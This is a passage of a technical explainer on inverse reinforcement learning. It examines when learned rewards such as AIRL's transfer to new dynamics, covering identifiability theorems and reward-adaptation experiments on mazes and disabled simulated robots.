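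The advantage is in fact a shaped version of the true reward, with the optimal value V\* as its potential. In the example, moving from s₀ to A scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and moving from s₀ to B scores 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. Shaping is supposed to be harmless, so the failure needs an explanation. It comes from attaching these scores to actions instead of to the moves themselves. If the −9 belongs to the move from s₀ to B, it follows that move when the actions are swapped: L now scores −9, R scores 0, and the agent correctly picks R. If it belongs to action R, it stays with R even though R now leads to A. Writing the shaped reward as a function of the state and action alone,

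r̂(s, a) = r(s) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, builds the training dynamics T into the reward. The cancellation in the shaping proof then fails as soon as T changes.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call the desirable kind of reward disentangled. A learned reward r' is disentangled with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. The advantage in the example is disentangled for a set that contains only the training dynamics, but not for one that also contains the swapped version. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same definition and examines which environments let a learner extract such a reward.

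"Optimal" here means soft-optimal, which makes the standard stricter in one respect. Doubling a reward leaves the ordinary optimal policy alone but makes the soft-optimal one less random, so a doubled reward no longer counts as disentangled. In return, the definition has a convenient equivalent: two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their soft Q-functions differ by an amount that depends only on the state,

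Q_r'(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − f(s)

The paper then gives two theorems for a true reward r(s) that depends only on the state. By Theorem 5.1, a state-only reward r'(s) found by IRL is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as r(s) in the training environment and the training dynamics satisfy a property called decomposability. By Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state only. Together, the theorems support restricting IRL to state-only rewards.

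The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 explains why anyone would want this. Subtracting the value equations for r from those for r' gives

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s)

for every action in s. Nothing on the left depends on the action, and neither does f(s), so the average of f over the next state must be the same whichever action the agent takes. If each action leads to one definite state, all the states that can follow s have the same f. The links spread this equality from state to state until f is the same everywhere. The two rewards then differ by a constant, which does not affect the best policy under any dynamics.

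### Where the condition fails

In the two-action example, A and B are linked because s₀ leads to both. Nothing leads to s₀, so s₀ is not linked to anything. Suppose IRL returns a reward that is correct in A and B but gives 5 in s₀, where the true reward is 0. The agent collects the 5 once, at the start, whatever it does next, so the mistake does not affect its behaviour and no number of demonstrations would reveal it.

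Now let the dynamics change so that action R leaves the agent in s₀. Under the learned reward, staying forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while taking L is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The agent therefore stays and earns a true return of 0, when it could have earned 9. The learned reward was state-only and fitted the training behaviour exactly, but these properties are not enough without the condition on the dynamics.

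*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses the same reasoning in one of its proofs: if an agent leaves a state at once and never returns, adding a constant to that state's reward doesn't affect the agent's decisions. The paper also describes a less obvious case, in which an agent visits groups of states in strict rotation. On a chessboard where every move goes to a neighbouring square, a piece alternates between white and black. Add 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1 from every black one. With γ at 0.9, the bonus on each white square cancels the discounted penalty on the next black one, so behaviour doesn't change. If the piece could later stand still, the altered reward might keep it on a white square when the original reward would not.

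Fu and colleagues point out that decomposability holds if the agent can stay in any state and can also travel between all the states. On the chessboard, a square that can lead both to itself and to its neighbours links the two colours. In the two-action example, a "stay" action during training would have linked s₀ to A and B, and an expert who chose not to stay would have shown that s₀ is not worth 5 a step.

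Theorem 5.1 also has a gap when outcomes are random. The proof needs f to be the same at all the possible next states, but the equation requires only that the average of f be the same for every action. Suppose there are two states, x and y, and every action in either state leads to x or y with equal probability. The states are linked, so the dynamics are decomposable by definition. But the actions have no effect, so a soft-optimal agent chooses among them at random whatever the reward is. Every state-only reward therefore fits its behaviour, including one that is higher in the wrong state. The theorem holds for deterministic dynamics, but for random dynamics it needs the stronger assumption that the actions differ enough for equal averages to imply equal values. Cao and colleagues later worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying rewards that do not depend on the action.

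AIRL puts the theorem to use by splitting f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

g is meant to capture the reward and h to absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h equals the optimal value up to a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, the true reward depends only on the state, and training succeeds completely. In the two-action example, which is not decomposable, the split isn't unique. Training fixes only the difference g(s₀) − h(s₀), at −9, so a reward of 0 with a value of 9 and a reward of 5 with a value of 14 fit equally well.

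Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on small, randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. With a reward that could also depend on the action, it returned a shaped advantage. They then changed the transition probabilities and computed a new policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward performed optimally, while the policy for the state–action reward did little better than random. Although these dynamics were random, the gap in the proof did no harm, because comparing four actions in each of 16 states gives 48 equations for 16 values of f, and for transition probabilities drawn at random these generally have no solution except a constant.

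### Must a disentangled reward ignore the next state?

Theorem 5.2 seems to conflict with the shaping theorem. By the cancellation argument, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward r(s) gives a reward with the same optimal policy as r under all dynamics. The new reward is therefore disentangled, but it depends on the next state s', which Theorem 5.2 rules out.

The conflict is real, and the theorem is too broad as stated. Fu and colleagues state it for rewards of the form r'(s, a, s'), but their proof uses a reward of the form r'(s, a). In a three-state world much like the two-action example, this reward gives +1 for action a and −1 for action b, whatever the actions lead to. When the proof swaps the effects of a and b, the reward therefore sends the agent to the wrong state. If the +1 had been given for reaching the good state instead, the agent would have chosen correctly after the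 swap. The proof thus supports the theorem for rewards that depend on states and actions, but not for rewards that also depend on the next state.

A corrected version covers both forms: with γ below 1 and at least two actions, a reward is disentangled for all dynamics exactly when it equals the true reward plus potential shaping. The shaping theorem, which also holds with the entropy term, supplies one half. For the other half, write d for the difference r' − r and choose dynamics in which one action keeps the agent in s, another action b takes it to a state x, and every action in x keeps it there. The equation from the proof of Theorem 5.1, applied to each kind of move, gives

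d(s, a, s) = −(1 − γ)f(s)

d(x, a, x) = −(1 − γ)f(x)

d(s, b, x) = γf(x) − f(s)

The first two lines determine f from the rewards alone, so the same f applies for every choice of s, x and b. It follows from the third line that the two rewards differ by shaping, with f as the potential. If neither reward may depend on the next state, γf(x) must be the same for every x, so the potential is constant and the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant.

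This correction widens the class of rewards that would transfer, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. In the training environment of the two-action example, action R never leads to A, so the demonstrations don't constrain r'(s₀, R, A), the reward for reaching A by taking R. A learner whose reward can depend on the next state could assign it the properly shaped value of 0, or −9, which reproduces the advantage and its failure. Fu and colleagues' advice to make the reward depend only on the state removes this freedom, so it remains sensible even though the theorem behind it is too strong.

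### What one environment leaves undecided

Economists and statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of possibilities. Rewards are partially identifiable from behaviour, and several papers have worked out how large the set is.

Cao and colleagues describe it for soft-optimal experts and rewards of the form r(s, a). Take the expert's policy π and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

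r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function. (The formula sets the weight on entropy to 1.) A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

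This family includes both the true reward, which results from setting v to the true values, and the log-policy reward, which results from setting v to zero everywhere. The log-policy reward treats the expert as having no interest in the future. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from preferences about later states. The expert may favour an action because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads to a good state.

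Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recently extended the result to continuous states and actions. When the dynamics and start distribution are fixed, the reward is identifiable only up to shaping, which is averaged here over the training dynamics, and up to arbitrary changes in situations the expert never meets.

How much the data reveal about the reward also depends on how the expert chooses actions. A perfectly optimal expert reveals only which actions are best. If each state has a single best action, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other fits the behaviour, but this reward again amounts to a copied policy. An expert that makes occasional mistakes reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake depends on how much reward it loses. In the two-action example, a maximum-entropy expert would choose R about once in 8,100 attempts. That rate corresponds to a loss of 9, from which a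 learner restricted to state-only rewards could work out that the reward per step is exactly 1 higher in A than in B.

Skalse and colleagues, and later Skalse and Abate, allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. They find that the behaviour of such an imperfect expert determines the reward up to two kinds of change, potential shaping and what they call S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution alters the rewards for the outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. It also allows any change to the reward for an outcome that never happens.

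Neither change matters if the agent stays in the training environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order there exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A reward learned from an imperfect expert therefore ranks every policy correctly, which is useful because real training usually stops before reaching the best policy. A reward learned from an optimal expert identifies the best policies but may rank the others wrongly. All of this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the expert makes mistakes. For one common model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its advantage, they show that the ranking stays correct if the assumed amount of randomness is wrong, but not if any other part of the model is.

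This guarantee does not hold in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average values we choose for the actions affected by the change in dynamics, some reward gives them those values and fits the training behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result: however small the change in dynamics, some pair of rewards that fit the training behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as two rewards can be, under a distance measure explained in a later section.

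Their illustration is a slippery grid whose edges wrap round. An agent that tries to move right lands on the square to its right or on one of the two squares diagonally to the right, each with probability one third. The other directions work in the same way. The following pair of rewards produces the effect:

| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
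| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. The averages also agree for the other three directions, so the two rewards produce identical behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

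A change in the discount factor can cause a similar problem. If the learned reward contains shaping based on the training discount γ₁, and the agent retrains with a different discount γ₂, the shaping bonuses no longer cancel. Each arrival in a state s' adds an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s') to the return, discounted to the time of the arrival. For example, if γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89 and a state has a potential of 100, every visit to it adds a spurious bonus of 1. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, Skalse and Abate find no guarantee for small changes in γ either, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

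These worst-case results show that a reward that fits the demonstrations can still fail badly, though a given algorithm may not choose such a reward. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards might avoid the strange pattern in the second column of the table. But its success would come from that preference, so a claim that the reward transfers would need evidence about the preference as well as the fit.

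One way to build in a preference is to limit the form of the reward. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, it cannot be redistributed among outcomes, which rules out the slippery grid example. Shaping is still possible in its averaged form, as the formula from Cao and colleagues shows, and the advantage in the two-action example is a reward of this kind. Making the reward depend only on the state also removes the ambiguity from shaping, when the dynamics allow it. Skalse and Abate add that any such restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

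### When the demonstrator cares about actions

Many true rewards fail that condition. A person carrying a heavy box cares about effort as well as where the box ends up, and hand-written rewards for walking robots usually penalise large motor commands. A state-only reward can't account for effort or the size of motor commands unless the state records them.

Suppose the two-action example has a second demonstrator, who doesn't care about being in A or B but finds action R painful. This person's true reward is 0 for L and −9 for R, the same values as the first demonstrator's advantage. The two people behave identically in the training environment, including how often they choose R by mistake. When the effects of the actions are swapped, the first person should switch to R and the second should continue with L. A learner that assumes a state-only reward will switch to R, which is right for the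 first person but gives the second a reward of −9. A learner that treats the advantage as the reward will stay with L, which is right only for the second person. No algorithm can learn from these demonstrations to choose correctly for both people, however many demonstrations it has.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the state-only restriction may worsen performance in practice. They tested AIRL on four standard control tasks and scored the policies it trained alongside its rewards, in the same environments used for training. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the version with an unrestricted reward scored 1,839.8, about the same as the expert's 1,811.2, while the state-only version scored 891.9. The state-only version also scored lower on the other three tasks, by smaller margins. The comparison doesn't show why. The true reward may depend on actions in ways that a state-only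 reward can't express, or the restricted reward may simply be harder to train on.

Choosing between state-only and action-dependent rewards therefore means making an assumption about the demonstrator, and demonstrations can test that assumption only if they come from more than one set of dynamics. The two people would act differently in the swapped world, and both Cao and colleagues and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prove that sufficiently different dynamics can settle such questions.

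## Retraining on a learned reward: the moved wall and the disabled ant

The guarantees for learned rewards assume unlimited data and perfect training, which no experiment has. Tests of reward adaptation measure how useful a learned reward is in practice by training a new policy on it after the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues ran two such tests of AIRL that later papers have copied. In one, a wall in a maze moves, and in the other, a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, loses the use of two legs.

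### How AIRL learns a reward

AIRL trains a policy π together with two functions of the state, the reward term g and the shaping term h. They combine into a score for each transition,

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

and this score enters the discriminator

D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / [exp f(s, a, s') + π(a | s)]

D estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert and not from the current policy. (GAIL's discriminator runs the other way and is high for the learner.) GAIL's discriminator is an unrestricted network, but AIRL's has π(a | s) built in, because the algorithm knows its own policy. Only f is left to learn. Training repeats four steps:

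1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust g and h so that D separates the expert's transitions from the learner's more accurately. A gradient step raises f on each expert transition in proportion to 1 − D, and lowers it on each learner transition in proportion to D, so the discriminator's worst mistakes count most.
3. Give each of the learner's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D).
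4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward.

Substituting the formula for D into the reward in step 3 gives f(s, a, s') − log π(a | s). The second term, averaged over the policy's behaviour, is an entropy bonus. Step 3 is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

For example, suppose the expert and the learner visit some state equally often. In that state, the expert goes right 90 per cent of the time and the learner 50 per cent. The best possible discriminator gives "right" a D of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and "left" a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. The learner's training reward is then 0.59 for going right and −1.61 for going left, so the learner starts to go right more often. Once it also goes right 90 per cent of the time, D is one half for both actions and the training reward is zero, but f still equals log 0.9 for "right" and log 0.1 for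 "left".

On its own, f is just the log-policy reward from earlier sections, which is why AIRL divides it into g and h. When training succeeds, f equals the expert's advantage, which in a deterministic environment with a state-only reward is r(s) + γV\*(s') − V\*(s). Setting the two expressions for f equal and collecting terms gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V\*(s) = γ[V\*(s') − h(s')]

The left side depends only on s and the right side only on s', so if the dynamics are decomposable, V\* − h is the same in every state, by the reasoning behind Theorem 5.1. Therefore h(s) = V\*(s) + c for some constant c, and substituting this back gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c. When outcomes are random, V\*(s') depends partly on chance, and Fu and colleagues treat f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

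The researchers transferred g to the new environment, but not h or the policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward. For comparison, they also trained a version whose reward term, g(s, a), can depend on the action.

The discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert from the current learner, so it can get worse at distinguishing the expert from earlier, less skilled learners. The learned reward may then give poor guidance to a new policy, which also starts out unskilled. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds of training.

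### The moved wall

In the random 16-state MDPs described earlier, Fu and colleagues computed each new policy by soft value iteration, a planning method that uses the known transition probabilities. The failure there was therefore due to the state–action reward, not the retraining. The maze and the ant have continuous states and actions, so the researchers had to train the new policies by trial and error, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

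In the maze, the agent is a point that has to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The way round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. The table gives the mean true return over five runs for the maze and the ant.

| What the researchers carried over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, run directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL's state–action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
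| GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL's state–action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| The true reward (oracle) | −8.45 | 315.5 |

GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning) is a forerunner of AIRL whose discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single transitions.

In the maze, the policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward closed 98 per cent of the gap between GAIL's policy and the oracle, and a map of the learned reward showed little trace of shaping. The policy retrained on AIRL's state–action reward headed for the old route, which the wall now blocked, and scored slightly worse than GAIL's policy, which was not retrained. The two-action example in the previous section showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

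### The disabled ant

The ant has a round body and four jointed legs. Fu and colleagues trained an expert to run forwards on all four, learned rewards from its demonstrations, and then shrank and disabled the two front legs. The intact ant runs with its body turned sideways. On the damaged ant, the policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward first turned the body to face forwards and then crawled with the two hind legs. GAIL's policy did not move the ant forwards.

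GAIL had learned to run well enough on the intact robot, scoring 1,358.7 against the expert's 1,537.9 in a separate comparison on an undamaged ant. But the demonstrations contain no example of turning before setting off or of crawling on two legs. GAIL's policy sends commands meant for four working legs, two of which no longer respond, and it receives no signal that anything is wrong. The new gait came from reinforcement learning on the damaged robot. The learned reward rated crawling above lying still, even though no expert had ever crawled.

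This explains why imitating one intact robot could not produce the gait, but other kinds of learned policy might. Liu and colleagues' LocoFormer also found new gaits on damaged robots, after training on many other bodies.

AIRL's score of 130.3 and GAIL's score of −58.8 also measure different things. AIRL's score measures reward adaptation, because a policy was fully trained on the damaged ant using the learned reward, while GAIL's measures policy generalisation, because its policy had no training on that ant. The 189-point gap therefore combines the effect of the reward with the effect of the extra training.

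A fairer comparison is between AIRL's two rewards, since the same algorithm learned both and both were used to retrain a policy on the damaged ant. The state-only reward led to a score of 130.3, and the state–action reward to −41.4. This is good evidence that the form of the reward matters. A state-only reward is not enough by itself, however, because GAN-GCL's also failed, with a score of −43.4. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GAN-GCL's discriminator, which learned poor rewards even for the original task.

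"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the behaviour that AIRL's state-only rewards produce as optimal or near-optimal. That is right for the maze but generous for the ant, where the retrained policy's average score was 41 per cent of the oracle's. The average alone can't show whether the learned reward or the retraining caused the shortfall, and the published table doesn't report how much the five runs varied.

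### A simple goal and a single change

Running forwards is an easy goal to recover. The standard ant's sensor readings include the forward speed of its body, so a reward can express the goal as one number from the current state. In these control tasks, Fu and colleagues also made AIRL's reward term linear, a weighted sum of its inputs. The algorithm therefore had to find a large weight for forward speed and small weights for everything else. Success on the ant shows that it could do this from demonstrations in which the body's speed and the movements of the legs always went together. It is little evidence of how AIRL would handle goals that a weighted sum can't express, or demonstrators who care how much effort they use.

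The test also can't distinguish between rewards that favour moving forwards. A reward for forward speed and a reward for distance covered to the right would both make the damaged ant crawl in the intended direction. They might differ on another task, for example if the ant had to stop at a line. The test is useful because it rules out rewards that depend on how the intact legs move, but many other rewards would still pass it.

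Finally, one damaged body is only one example of new dynamics. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, tried two changes to the ant. OPIRL keeps AIRL's way of dividing the discriminator but learns from a store of past experience, so it needs fewer new trials. The researchers learned a reward on an intact ant and retrained on an "AmputatedAnt" with two shortened front legs and on a "BigAnt" with all its legs doubled in length. They also repeated the maze test. The numbers are means over five training runs:

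| Method | Maze | BigAnt | AmputatedAnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, policy run directly | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| OPOLO, policy run directly | −36.0 | −23.5 | −47.2 |
| AIRL, retrained | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| f-IRL, retrained | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| OPIRL, retrained | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| Oracle | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

DAC and OPOLO are imitation methods, and f-IRL is a reward-learning method that matches how often the expert visits each state. Retraining on OPIRL's reward achieved 85 per cent of the oracle's score on the AmputatedAnt but only 37 per cent on the BigAnt, where the standard deviation was 1,434.5. Retraining on f-IRL's reward achieved 63 per cent on the AmputatedAnt and 10 per cent on the BigAnt, and in the maze it did worse than the imitation policies. If Hoshino and colleagues had tested only the AmputatedAnt, f-IRL would have looked like a fairly reliable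 way to learn transferable rewards.

### Reproducing AIRL's result

AIRL itself did badly in all three of these tests, including close copies of the two in which Fu and colleagues had reported success. But it had not learned the original task either. When Hoshino and colleagues tested it on the intact ant, its co-trained policy scored between −44.0 and 56.9, depending on the number of demonstrations, while the expert scored 4,875.1. They attribute this to too little training, since each method had only a million steps in the environment. A reward learned alongside a policy that never learned to walk is bound to fail on a damaged robot, so the −9.1 is evidence about how much training AIRL needs, not about whether its rewards transfer.

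*f-IRL* (2020) reports a similar difficulty. Its researchers used Fu and colleagues' own code for the ant, with 16 expert trajectories, but could not match AIRL's published performance, so they copied the AIRL and GAIL scores from the original paper. They trained their own policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer algorithm that reuses past experience, whereas the copied scores came from policies trained with TRPO. Any advantage for f-IRL in that comparison could come partly from the better training algorithm. The retrained ant also moved differently, using its two disabled legs as supports while it crawled.

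Tests with the same name can use different robots. *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to longer sequences of actions, also has an "Amputated Ant", but only one of its legs is shortened, and the task is to crawl sideways. AIRL scored 134.3 on it, close to the 130.3 that Fu and colleagues reported, but this doesn't replicate their result because the ants' bodies differ. On *oIRL*'s version of the ant with doubled legs, AIRL scored −11.6.

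### Learning from two damaged ants

The experiments so far all learned the reward from one intact robot. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) used demonstrations from two robots with different disabilities. Its method, TraIRL, is meant to find what the two have in common. One ant had legs 1 and 2 disabled and the other had legs 0 and 3 disabled, so each leg worked in one set of demonstrations and was disabled in the other. Each ant supplied 50 expert trajectories. The test ants had either legs 1 and 3 or legs 0 and 2 disabled.

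TraIRL is based on the idea that two ants with different working legs move their legs differently but their bodies similarly. A neural network called an encoder, shared by both robots, compresses each state into 16 numbers. A separate decoder for each robot reconstructs the full state from those numbers, which pushes the encoder towards a description that suits both. A discriminator compares the expert's compressed states with the learner's, and a small separate network learns a reward from the discriminator's output. For the test, Gui and Doshi froze the reward and trained a new policy on it with SAC, using no demonstrations from the test robot.

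The new policies scored 2,917.9 and 3,156.5 on the two test robots, or 87 and 88 per cent of the scores of experts trained on the true reward. I2L, the best of the three earlier methods in the comparison, reached 77 and 73 per cent. AIRL-ME, a version of AIRL for demonstrations from several environments, reached 62 and 61 per cent.

Gui and Doshi also examined what the encoder had learned by changing one sensor reading at a time and measuring how much the compressed state changed. For the ant, the forward speed of the body had the largest effect. This supports the view that the task amounts to finding one number among the sensor readings. The encoder was trained only on damaged ants, which favoured ignoring the movements of any particular leg.

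A further experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of robots. Leg 0 was disabled in both sets of demonstrations, and the test robot had only leg 0 working. TraIRL's reward led to a score of 152.2, compared with 1,655.4 for the expert, and none of the earlier methods scored above 169.0. The learned reward did not transfer, even though the goal was unchanged and the sensor readings still included forward speed. Gui and Doshi attribute this to the robot's movement on leg 0, which produces compressed states unlike any covered by the demonstrations. When they gave TraIRL one expert trajectory from the test robot, its score rose to 1,396.6.

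They tested learning from a single robot on Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner. Each row gives the robot that supplied the demonstrations and each column the robot used for retraining:

| Demonstrations from | Rear leg disabled | Front leg disabled | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
| Intact | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
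| Expert's score | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

Each reward worked well on the robot it came from. Transferring a reward from the intact robot to a damaged one, as Fu and colleagues did with the ant, kept just over half of the expert's score, while transferring between the two damaged robots kept only 10 to 16 per cent. These rewards depended only on the state, so the restriction that let AIRL succeed on the ant does not guarantee transfer. Villin and colleagues describe the same limitation more generally, saying that a reward learned in one environment transfers only to dynamics that leave largely the same ambiguities.

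Scores on the robots that supplied the demonstrations can be a poor guide to transfer. With demonstrations from both damaged Half-Cheetahs, TraIRL scored 5,835 on the intact one. When Gui and Doshi removed the part of the training that reconstructs states, scores on the two damaged robots fell only from about 4,400 to about 4,100, but the score on the intact robot fell to 1,084. They also varied a setting that limits how sharply the discriminator can change. The value that worked best on the damaged robots gave only 3,228 on the intact one. The published results use the value that scored best on the intact robot, and choosing it that way requires knowing the true reward in the new environment.

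TraIRL had more trouble when the goal was a place instead of a direction. In a simulation of a robot arm helping a disabled person, Gui and Doshi learned a reward from two feeding tasks and used it to train the arm to scratch an itch. With the learned reward alone, TraIRL scored −20.1, slightly worse than I2L's −19.6. Adding a fixed bonus for reaching the itch raised I2L's score to −10.1 and TraIRL's to −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2. The bonus supplied the new goal's location, so the improvement does not show that the learned reward contained that information.

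### Why the scores cannot be compared across papers

A reader who set these results side by side might conclude that reward learning on the disabled ant had improved more than twentyfold in eight years. The oracles' scores show that this is wrong:

| Paper and method | Disabled legs | Score after retraining | Oracle | Share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, AIRL | Two front, also shrunk | 130.3 | 315.5 | 41% |
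| Hoshino and colleagues, f-IRL | Two front, shortened | 463.1 | 729.9 | 63% |
| Hoshino and colleagues, OPIRL | Two front, shortened | 621.9 | 729.9 | 85% |
| Gui and Doshi, TraIRL | 1 and 3 | 2,917.9 | 3,369.1 | 87% |
| Gui and Doshi, TraIRL | 0 and 2 | 3,156.5 | 3,590.6 | 88% |
| Gui and Doshi, TraIRL | 1, 2 and 3 | 152.2 | 1,655.4 | 9% |

The oracle's score rises from 315.5 to more than 3,000, although it does not depend on how well anyone learns a reward. In Gui and Doshi's experiments, even an expert with one working leg scored five times as much as Fu and colleagues' oracle with two. A score of 152.2 was a failure in the last paper, though it is higher than the 130.3 that was a success in the first.

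Several differences between the experiments could contribute to the gap in scores. Fu and colleagues, and later Hoshino and colleagues, used modified versions of Ant-v2, an environment from OpenAI's Gym library. Gui and Doshi used the ant from Gymnasium, Gym's successor. Its disabled legs only failed to respond to commands, while those in the earlier papers were also shorter, which changes how the robot can support itself. The reward formula or the episode length may also differ. For example, a bonus for each step without a fall would add a lot to the score of any robot that stayed upright. The gap can't be a fixed amount added to every score, since policies that failed in Gui and Doshi's experiments scored close to 150.

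The training algorithm also affects the oracle's score. Fu and colleagues trained their oracle with TRPO, and it scored 315.5. Hoshino and colleagues trained theirs with SAC on a similar robot, and it scored 729.9. If the robots and rewards were the same, AIRL's 130.3 would be only 18 per cent of the SAC oracle's score. A better algorithm might also have raised the score achieved with AIRL's reward, so the true share could be higher or lower than 41 per cent. Dividing by the oracle's score removes much of the difference in scale, but the result still depends on how well the oracle was trained.

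Scores on the maze are easier to compare across papers. The oracle scored −8.45 in Fu and colleagues' paper and −8.4 in Hoshino and colleagues'. Because these scores are so close, it is reasonable to compare AIRL's −8.82 in the first paper with its −44.4 in the second and conclude that the second attempt did much worse.

### Changing the direction as well as the legs

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, report scores as a share of the expert's, which avoids the problem of scale. They also made the ant's task harder by varying the goal. Their ants have one, two or three working legs, in all 14 possible combinations, and must move forwards, backwards, left or right. Of the 56 pairings of body and direction, 44 were used for demonstrations and 12 for tests. The body and direction in each test had both appeared in the demonstrations, but never together.

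ConTraIRL uses two encoders, one for the body and one for the goal. The body encoder is trained to give similar outputs for the same body moving in different directions, and the goal encoder to give similar outputs for different bodies moving in the same direction. The reward for a state is its similarity to experts with the same body plus its similarity to experts with the same goal, both measured at the same stage of the movement.

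On the ant, ConTraIRL averaged 0.93 of the expert's score and TraIRL averaged 0.57. When the direction stayed fixed and only the legs varied, they scored 0.97 and 0.96. So with demonstrations from enough damaged bodies, the two methods perform about equally well on the original problem of getting an ant to move forwards on different legs. A version of ConTraIRL with a single encoder for both kinds of information scored only 0.27 on the varied directions.

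ConTraIRL receives information about the test robot, so these numbers do not measure the same kind of transfer as Fu and colleagues' test. It gets labels from the environment for the working legs, the required direction and the stage of the movement, and it sees 20 per cent of the states from one expert trajectory on the test robot. When Gui and colleagues halved this sample on Half-Cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 0.95 to 0.53. It fell to 0.27 with 5 per cent of the states and to 0.04 with none. The other methods also scored 0.06 or less without the sample.

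In the published algorithm, the test robot's policy is also co-trained with the reward from the start, so the score of 0.93 does not show whether the finished reward could train a new policy. A high score on this test also does not require a learned reward. SFM, an imitation method that matches the expert's states directly and learns no explicit reward, scored 0.88 with the same demonstrations and the same sample from the test robot.

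## Policy generalisation and reward adaptation compared in one experiment

Fu and colleagues compared two approaches in a new environment: using GAIL's policy and retraining a policy on AIRL's reward. The approaches therefore differed in algorithm as well as in training. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) took both the policy and the reward from a single system, and labelled the two approaches "policy generalisation" and "reward adaptation" in their results.

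PEMIRL (probabilistic embeddings for meta-inverse reinforcement learning) extends AIRL to families of related tasks, such as reaching different places in the same maze. AIRL would need a new set of demonstrations for each place. PEMIRL learns from a mixed pool of demonstrations that are not labelled by task, and can then infer a reward for a new task from one demonstration.

### A task variable inferred from one demonstration

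PEMIRL represents each task by a short list of numbers, m, known as a latent variable because nobody supplies its value. In the maze, m could come to encode the position of the goal. Three neural networks use it:

- an inference model q(m | τ), which takes a trajectory τ and gives a probability distribution over m;
- a reward f = g(s, m) + γh(s', m) − h(s, m), which is AIRL's reward term and shaping term with m as an extra input;
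- a policy π(a | s, m), which can behave differently for each m.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw demonstrations from the pool and infer an m from each.
2. Run the policy with each m, keeping m fixed for the whole episode.
3. Adjust the inference model and the reward so that the trajectories reveal more clearly which m produced them.
4. Adjust the reward again, as in AIRL, so that the discriminator separates the expert's transitions from the policy's.
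5. Improve the policy with TRPO, using the discriminator's output as its reward.

Step 3 is the main addition to AIRL. Without it, Yu and colleagues argue, the reward could simply ignore m and score every task in the same way. They prevent this by maximising the mutual information between m and the trajectories that the reward favours, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about m:

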